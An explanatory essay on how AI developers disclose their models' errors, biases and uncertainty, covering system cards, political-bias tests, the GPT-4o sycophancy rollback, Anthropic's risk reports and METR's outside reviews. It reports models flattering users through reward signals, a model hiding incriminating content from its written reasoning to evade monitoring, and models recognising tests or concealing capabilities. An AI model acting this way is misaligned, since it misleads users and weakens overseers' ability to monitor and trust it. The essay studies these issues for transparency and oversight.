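# How AI developers disclose their models' limitations, biases and uncertainty, and what this does to user trust

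## What counts as disclosure, and what does it mean to trust a chatbot?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies. Some replies are false or slanted, and the wording often gives no hint of it. Developers publish reports on what their models get wrong, put warnings beside the chat box, and train the models to admit doubt. These all count as disclosure of limits, which means any statement by a developer or its model about what the model gets wrong, how it is biased or how unsure it is.

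Users have trouble judging the answers unaided. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that people often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate. A wrong answer can have all three qualities. The developer has tested the model and knows more about its faults than most customers could, so it is the obvious one to disclose them. But it also sells the product, which is one reason to check what its disclosures contain and how they affect readers.

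### Where the disclosures appear

The most detailed disclosures are documents that developers publish when they release a model. For large chatbots these are system cards, long reports on a model's uses, test results, risks and known faults. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it can better control the written reasoning it produces before answering and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable everywhere. Anthropic similarly disclosed that it rated its model Claude Sonnet 5 as less well aligned (less reliably inclined to behave as its developer intends) than the company's more capable recent models.

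A notice on the screen is much shorter than a system card and reaches people who never open one. The standard example is "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false chatbot answers, classes this as a general warning. It stays the same for every question and answer. A specific warning would tell users which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, or why, such as that the chatbot often invents page numbers.

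A chatbot can also disclose how sure it is in its own answers. It may open with "I'm not sure, but…" or give a figure, as in "I am 60% confident that…"; both examples come from Passi and colleagues. Users can also ask. A writer for Plus, a mathematics magazine, asked ChatGPT an easy question, the capital of France, and how sure it was. It answered "Paris" and "I am completely certain about this". A chatbot can state its confidence without being well calibrated, which is the term researchers use when stated confidence matches how often the answers are right.

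These disclosures differ in scope. A system card describes a model as a whole, and a fixed notice applies to every answer, but a hedge inside an answer applies only to that answer.

### Errors, bias and uncertainty

OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page for users, covers all the main kinds of limitation in a few paragraphs. OpenAI lists errors such as wrong dates and definitions, and invented quotations, studies and citations. People in the field call such statements hallucinations, meaning statements that sound plausible but are false or have no basis in the model's sources.

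On the same page, OpenAI also warns users about bias, saying that ChatGPT may present a single perspective as absolute truth, oversimplify a complex issue or misrepresent how far scientists agree. This is harder to catch than a wrong date, because an answer can be slanted without containing a false sentence. Passi and colleagues mention other forms of bias, including stereotyping and the tendency of models to echo the user. In tests they cite, more than 90% of the answers to philosophical questions matched the views that users had described when introducing themselves.

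Uncertainty concerns how likely the model is to be right on a particular question, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may express high confidence in a wrong answer. A model can disclose uncertainty by hedging or by declining to answer, and declining can greatly reduce its errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 99% of the questions, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The two models got a similar share of the questions right, but someone who believed every answer given would be right about a quarter of the time with o4-mini (24 of every 99 answers) and nearly half the time with gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 of every 48).

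Disclosing a model's limitations, biases or uncertainty is different from disclosing that AI is involved at all. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss alongside error warnings, requires that users know about the AI and can identify AI-generated content. A bank could comply by labeling its assistant as an AI on every screen without mentioning that the assistant misquotes fees. People use the word "disclosure" for both AI labels and error warnings, but researchers who study them are asking different questions.

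### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behavior

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, defines trust as the attitude that a human or machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behavior. A person relies on a chatbot by acting on its answer, whether or not they trust it.

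Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain taken from psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the act, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance. People who distrust the machine and feel sure of themselves tend to choose manual control, while people who doubt their own skill tend to rely on the machine. A student with ten minutes left before a deadline may well paste in an answer from a chatbot she distrusts.

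Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) offer a rival definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us* joins the two accounts in a simple model in which a person weighs the attitude against the risk she perceives to form the intention. The same opinion of a chatbot can therefore lead someone to accept its film recommendation and refuse its advice on a drug dose.

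People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined their benefits. With chatbots, overreliance means acting on wrong answers, and under-reliance means ignoring right ones.

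Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two things a user may do between reading an answer and acting on it. Skepticism is recognizing that the answer may be wrong or needs checking, and verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check succeeds. Neither determines what the user does next. A patient may doubt a chatbot's advice, look at a website, miss the error and follow the advice anyway. Another may reject the same advice without checking anything. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study they reviewed measured reliance but few measured skepticism, so researchers often infer what people thought from what they did.

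Telling people about a fault need not stop them from using a machine. Lee and See cite work showing that operators rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable results lowers trust more than a large but constant one. Pilots who knew that a prediction aid was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the aid and the raw data. But knowing about a fault helps an operator most when the fault repeats, and chatbots are less regular. Passi and colleagues point out that the same question can produce different answers, so a chatbot user who knows about one past error can probably infer less about the next.

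### Well-placed trust

Raising trust is a poor goal if people can trust a machine too much as well as too little. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this case about public life in general in a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* She calls it a cliché that trust has declined, that we should have more of it and that we should rebuild it, and she thinks all three claims are misconceived. If a pollster asks whether you trust schoolteachers, the sensible reply is "To do what?" O'Neill might trust a teacher she knows to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. The people who gave their savings to the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff trusted too much. She concludes that "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim".

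In her lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed, though misplaced trust can be quite valuable to people who profit from deceiving others. Misplaced mistrust also harms people, and her example is parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so risked measles for their own and other people's children. She argues that people need evidence that the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. For a chatbot, competence and reliability are mostly questions about the model, while honesty is mostly a question about the company that writes the disclosures.

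O'Neill's everyday example of good evidence is a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, so she has reason to believe what it tells her about the socks. A developer that puts a line about possible mistakes under the chat box takes no comparable risk.

O'Neill (2002) also does not think that more information is always better. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she argues that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, and that too much information they cannot check leaves people cynical and half-believing. As evidence, she notes that trust seems to have declined as transparency increased. This is the weaker part of her argument, because it relies on the two trends happening at the same time, and she herself doubts in the same lectures that people trust less than they used to. She says people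 tell pollsters that they distrust hospital consultants but still want their operations.

In that last remark, O'Neill treats what people do as the better gauge of trust, at least where they have a choice. By Lee and See's definitions, the patient's decision is reliance, which may have causes other than trust. Someone who calls ChatGPT untrustworthy but uses it every day may trust it after all, or may rely on it for other reasons, so usage figures alone cannot show how far people trust it. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", an aim O'Neill shares.

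### An example with 100 answers

The goal is appropriate reliance, which Passi and colleagues define as accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If a chatbot gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong, a user who accepts all of them acts on 20 errors.

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The developer adds a warning that makes her warier but doesn't help her tell which answers to doubt, so she rejects a fifth of them at random. On average, she rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and keeps 64 right and 16 wrong. If the developer had instead added a signal that tends to appear with wrong answers, and she had used it to reject 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones, she would have kept 75 right and 5 wrong.

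| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Rejects a fifth at random | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| Follows the signal | 75 | 5 | about 6% |

The warning and the signal both reduce the number of answers the user accepts from 100 to 80, and a survey might find the same drop in trust. But the warning leads her to reject answers at random, which leaves the error rate among the accepted answers unchanged, while the signal leads her to reject 15 of the 20 wrong answers and five correct ones. If she looks up all 20 rejected answers in either case and finds the truth every time, she ends with 84 right answers after the warning and 95 after the signal.

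Her overall opinion of the chatbot may have been accurate from the start. She could know that it is right four times in five without knowing which answers are wrong. The signal improves what Lee and See call resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust separates more capable performance from less capable performance.

The best policy also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one loses *c*, and a rejected answer is worth nothing, then accepting everything yields 80 − 20*c*, rejecting a fifth at random yields 64 − 16*c*, and following the signal yields 75 − 5*c*. Random rejection beats full acceptance only when *c* is above 4, but then both totals are negative and the user would do better to ignore the chatbot altogether. Rejecting answers at random is therefore never the best policy in this example. Following the signal is the best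 of these options for any *c* between one third and 15.

In real use, though, chatbot answers are often partly right, and sometimes nobody has the correct answer to compare them with. Accepting an answer can also be sensible even if it later proves wrong. Passi and colleagues quote Fok and Weld (2023), who imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and gets advice from a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, she should take the advice, and one rare failure does not make that a bad decision. By the same reasoning, a user who would get only 50 of the 100 questions right on her own has good reason to accept all the chatbot's answers, unless something helps her identify the doubtful ones.

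A fixed notice cannot do that by itself, because the same words appear beside all 100 answers. It can help if it prompts her to check an answer or to use something she already knows, such as that chatbots tend to invent citations.

Experiments have produced results much like the random case. Blanchard and colleagues report that a disclaimer and other aids tested by Bo and colleagues reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but specific falsehoods written by AI influenced them as much as before. A disclosure that lowers trust succeeds or fails depending on whether the answers people stop accepting are the wrong ones.

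## How do developers look for bias and mistaken assumptions in their own models?

A developer can only warn users about faults it has found, and what it finds depends on what it thought to look for. Companies test models before release, investigate failures afterwards, and write down doubts that they can't resolve. Occasionally they let outsiders check their conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their efforts to show how each of these methods works in practice.

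### Two tests for political bias

To test for political bias, a developer needs a set of questions, a definition of a biased answer and a way of scoring. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company drew the topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural disputes such as gender roles. Each topic has five versions of the question: neutral, mildly liberal, emotionally charged liberal, mildly conservative and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", and the charged liberal one asks why Americans are funding "racist border militarization".

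OpenAI then listed five ways an answer can be biased. The model may dismiss the user's viewpoint as illegitimate, amplify the user's slant, present political opinions as its own, cover only one side where several legitimate views exist, or refuse to discuss politics without a valid reason. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Bias appeared mostly in answers to the charged questions, and charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones.

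One weakness is that GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested. OpenAI checked the grader against its own sample answers, so a bias shared by the company's staff and its model could go unnoticed.

OpenAI also applied its scoring to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers show any sign of political bias. It attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. Because most answers aren't about politics, the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

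Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, uses pairs of requests instead. The tester asks a model for the same thing from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, and compares the replies. The set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, mainly for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence for both sides. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

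| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. In this test, Claude's included instructions to be politically balanced, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the scores, so this difference may partly explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5. But Gemini scored highest, and it had no system prompt either.

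Anthropic checked its grader more thoroughly than OpenAI did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models trained on much the same text may share a slant, so their agreement doesn't establish that their judgments are accurate. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a rerun of 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

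Anthropic also measured how often each model acknowledged the opposing view. Eleven days after publication, the company corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure from 28% to 35%, which moved it from below Llama 4 (31%) to just above Grok 4 (34%). The ranking on this measure is evidently fragile, but Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions, so others can rerun the test.

### What the tests take neutrality to be

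Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, criticized OpenAI for leaving a key term undefined. OpenAI does offer its five behaviors as a working definition, based on the general principle that a question's slant should not change the reasoning, coverage or facts in the answer. Anthropic's principle is that mirror-image requests should get equally good replies.

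The same model can score differently under these principles. A chatbot that enthusiastically agrees with every partisan who talks to it treats both sides alike, so it could do well on Anthropic's main measure, although it would probably score poorly on the count of answers that acknowledge opposing views. OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying the user's slant.

Equal treatment can also mislead, because two equally convincing essays give a false picture of a question where the evidence strongly favors one side. Both companies allow for this. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", and Anthropic asks Claude for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But in both tests the company decides which questions those are. Anthropic also trains Claude towards traits such as not being identifiable from its answers as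 conservative or liberal, so its test largely measures how well Claude meets Anthropic's own idea of fairness.

Both tests also deal mainly with American politics, as both companies say. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. More fundamentally, a scale from US liberal to US conservative is poor at detecting assumptions that both camps share. A reader in another country might find both halves of an even-handed pair slanted in the same direction.

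An executive order by President Trump requires chatbots to be free of political bias if their makers do business with the US government. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the order defines bias in a way that tends to favor the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity programs. Developers who want federal contracts thus have a commercial reason to publish a good neutrality score and to care how officials define neutrality.

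Neither company's headline score comes from ordinary users, who may judge answers differently from a grading model. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular chatbots. Perceptions can be wrong, and the study tested earlier models, so it doesn't refute the companies' results. The finding still matters to a company like Anthropic, which says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the spectrum.

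### How OpenAI released a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning inclined to please the user at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

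OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". He was much happier with the longer account that followed within days, which he compared to a good postmortem on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

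That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the mechanism. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several reward signals (such as correctness, safety and whether users like them), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

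Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence:

- Its standard automated tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged flattery.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it.

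OpenAI released the model because its quantitative results were good, despite testers' unease. It now calls that decision "the wrong call".

The trial numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to judge it. Users tend to approve of agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to flatter them in training would also do well in the trial. Only the expert testers were judging the model on something other than user approval.

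OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also said it would describe known limitations when announcing smaller updates, having barely announced this one. These commitments are useful, but the new tests are for a fault that millions of users had already found. A review after a failure is a good way to explain that failure, but it helps with the next one only if the company draws a broader lesson. OpenAI tried to do this by committing to give more weight to human testers when their impressions conflict with the metrics.

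### Putting doubts in writing

Some doubts are hard to test. A bias test compares a model with a standard the developer chose, so the developer can't use the test to check whether that standard was right.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, and which the company uses in training. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that current models may hold mistaken beliefs or have flawed values. Because of this, it wants Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict, even above its ethical judgment. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, so people should still be able to step in and correct Claude's values if they have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

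To a user, an admission this broad is just another general warning, like "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It matters mostly for design, since a company that expects hidden flaws has a reason to build in ways of correcting them. However, Claude learns to respect oversight through the same imperfect training that might have given it flawed values, so it may not learn this properly either. Requiring Claude to respect oversight is a sensible precaution, but Anthropic still has to test whether it does.

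Doubts are more informative when a developer ties them to a particular conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In the limitations section of its chapter on misaligned models, Anthropic writes that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believes. If models behave well because they know someone is testing them, good test results are weaker evidence of safety, and readers can check which of Anthropic's arguments depend on those results. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude, as Anthropic's own model, is not an independent reviewer.

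### What an outside reviewer found

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The most revealing reviews are about AI's effect on the company's own research. If models speed up the development of better models, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone is prepared for them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its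 own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

The value of an outside review depends on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

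METR received far more information for its review of the August report's claims about research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about eleven weeks giving METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could black out non-public information, and METR could say where this affected its findings.

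The dispute is over whether research progress is now twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets its threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

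The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two there, but said it seemed plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

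Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was less than two was accurate but incomplete. Its best guess was below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it understated the speed-up by leaving out how uncertain the estimate was and how close it was to two. A reader who learns only that the speed-up is less than two can't tell whether it is 1.97 or 1.2, and that difference determines whether the company is close to its own warning threshold.

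METR published its own estimate alongside the review. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa notes that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is a composite of test scores that rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) reported, without these qualifications, that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

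Much of the remaining evidence is secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason for a company worried about an AI race, though the secrecy could also help Anthropic against its competitors. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but thought they were an acceptable tradeoff for getting the report.

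Despite its limits, the review gave the public a better idea of where Anthropic stood. The company had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

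### Testing the user as well as the model

All of these methods examine the model or the company's reasoning about it. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should also measure overreliance, which depends as much on the user as on the model. Accuracy tests measure how often a model is wrong, but not how often people act on its wrong answers.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot. Version A gets 92% of answers right, but its wording is so confident that people accept 90% of its mistakes. Version B gets 90% right and signals doubt well enough that people accept only 40% of its mistakes. A developer that looked only at accuracy would release A, even though people would accept 72 mistakes in every 1,000 answers from A and only 40 from B.

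The developer could get such numbers by giving people questions with known answers, showing them the model's replies and recording which ones they accept. It should also count the right answers that people reject, because otherwise the best score might go to a chatbot that hedges so much that nobody believes it.

The GPT-4o episode is a good argument for this proposal. Before the launch, OpenAI ran a trial with real users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. None of these would show whether the model's answers had led someone to a bad decision, and a person who has just received bad but flattering advice may well press thumbs-up.

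Measuring reliance is slower and more expensive than running a grading model over 1,350 pairs of requests. People's habits also change as they get used to a chatbot, so a one-hour experiment may not predict what they will do after six months. And the kind of personal advice that went wrong with GPT-4o rarely has a correct answer to check it against. Measuring reliance is still worth trying for factual questions, since even a rough measure would have distinguished version A from version B.

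### Who should choose the tests?

A developer examining its own models won't test for a problem that nobody at the company has thought of or wants to find. It may also fail to test for a problem it knows about. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy and written a rule against it, but they had no test for it that could stop a launch. The problem may therefore lie less in what a company can imagine than in what it chooses to measure, and commercial pressure can influence that choice.

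People usually defend developers' examination of their own models by saying that only the developer has the necessary access. Outsiders could not have known in April 2025 that some testers felt uneasy, or that a new reward signal had weakened an old one. In 2026 they could not have estimated the pace of Anthropic's research from its public releases, because the company kept some of its strongest models for internal use.

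The strength of this reply depends on what is being tested. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot 1,350 pairs of political questions, and Hall and his coauthors didn't need permission to ask people what they thought of the answers. A developer therefore has little claim to be the sole judge of its model's political bias, except before release or when the evidence is private traffic, as with OpenAI's 0.01%. Outsiders can also run experiments on reliance once a model is released, but only the developer can run them in time to change the launch. For evidence on the speed of internal research, outsiders depend almost completely on the developer.

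Even there, the need for access is a reason to involve the developer, but not to let it choose the questions or judge the answers. METR worked from Anthropic's data and reached its own conclusions, some of them unwelcome. It found the miscounted survey answer in a report that Anthropic's staff had already checked and published. But Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and it decided what evidence the public could see. An arrangement like this gives a good deal of protection against honest mistakes but less against a company that wants to hide something, because the reviewer depends on that company for the data and readers can't check most of what the reviewer saw.

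## What do developers publish about their models' limits, and how complete is it?

System cards grew out of model cards, which were short documents that researchers designed for simple programs. The system cards for the largest chatbots are now about as long as a novella.

### From two pages to two hours

Margaret Mitchell and eight coauthors, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, test results and caveats. They also asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other people.

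For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model. About 17% of the cards had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations, while about three-quarters had one on training. Because the site is open to anyone, these figures show how the format has been used in the past and don't describe today's largest companies. They do suggest that a template with a heading for limitations isn't enough to make people write about them.

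Unlike a smile detector, which does one job, a chatbot gives medical advice, writes code and operates other software, and its behavior also depends on the filters and instructions around the model. Developers therefore moved to system cards, which cover all of this. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 such documents, lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading. Astra's is the longest OpenAI card in that collection, but it is below the average because Anthropic's cards tend to be longer.

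### Errors, bias and uncertainty in the cards

A long card can still include little about the faults ordinary users encounter. OpenAI's Astra card has about one page on hallucinations, starting on page 19. The next 50 or so pages cover alignment, or whether Astra misbehaves (pages 20–43), and monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning (pages 43–71).

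That isn't unreasonable in itself, because a hallucination rate fits on one line, while a search for hidden misbehavior takes many experiments that each need explaining. Other parts of the card are also relevant to errors, including a section on health and two tests of whether Astra deceives users, one with a broken search tool.

The hallucination section has a single subheading, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". These cases are a demanding test because they come from real use. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so the set would not include a convincing false citation that nobody looked up.

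No heading before page 71 of the Astra card mentions bias, calibration or uncertainty, though headings are only a rough guide to contents. OpenAI published its political bias test separately, in 2025, and that test covered older models. Readers who want to know how biased Astra is, or how much to trust it when it sounds confident, have no obvious place to look in the card.

OpenAI also spreads information across several cards. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety approach as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. This avoids repetition, but readers who want the full account have to read all three cards.

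In its cards, Anthropic describes a different kind of uncertainty, about the tests themselves. It warns that its models may recognize when they are being tested, which Campsie and colleagues also mention. This warning is useful to researchers but much less useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer about a tax deadline.

IBM's risk disclosure for a small model in its Granite 3 family is brief. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the results, which are seven scores on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better. They range from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception. The scores are quick to read, but a bank couldn't learn from the 0.85 for discrimination how often the model would treat two similar customers differently. None of the seven scores covers ordinary factual mistakes.

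### The transparency index

IBM nevertheless came top of the index by a wide margin. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or none. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. For example, a developer earns one point for testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results at the same time as the model.

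Seven companies filled in reports for the index. The researchers compiled the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The researchers acknowledge that the scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company put into answering.

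The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14.

| Company | Sells mainly to | Total (out of 100) | Risk indicators met (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | 5 |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | 3 |
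| Google | Both | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | 1 |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Both | 14 | 0 |

A company's total score is a poor guide to how much it discloses about its models' faults, because most of the indicators concern other things. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned every point on computing power and came second overall. But it met only two of the five indicators in the risk category, which has included limitations since 2025. OpenAI met three, though its total score was half of Writer's.

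Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while a record of its risks could help someone sue. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that a model did well partly because its training data included the questions.

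Companies give reasons for withholding information. Google, for example, argued that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer its models, and that details of training data could help someone poison the data. These are fair points about how Google builds its models, but they don't justify withholding a finished chatbot's error rate, which a competitor could measure with an ordinary account.

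### Businesses get more than consumers

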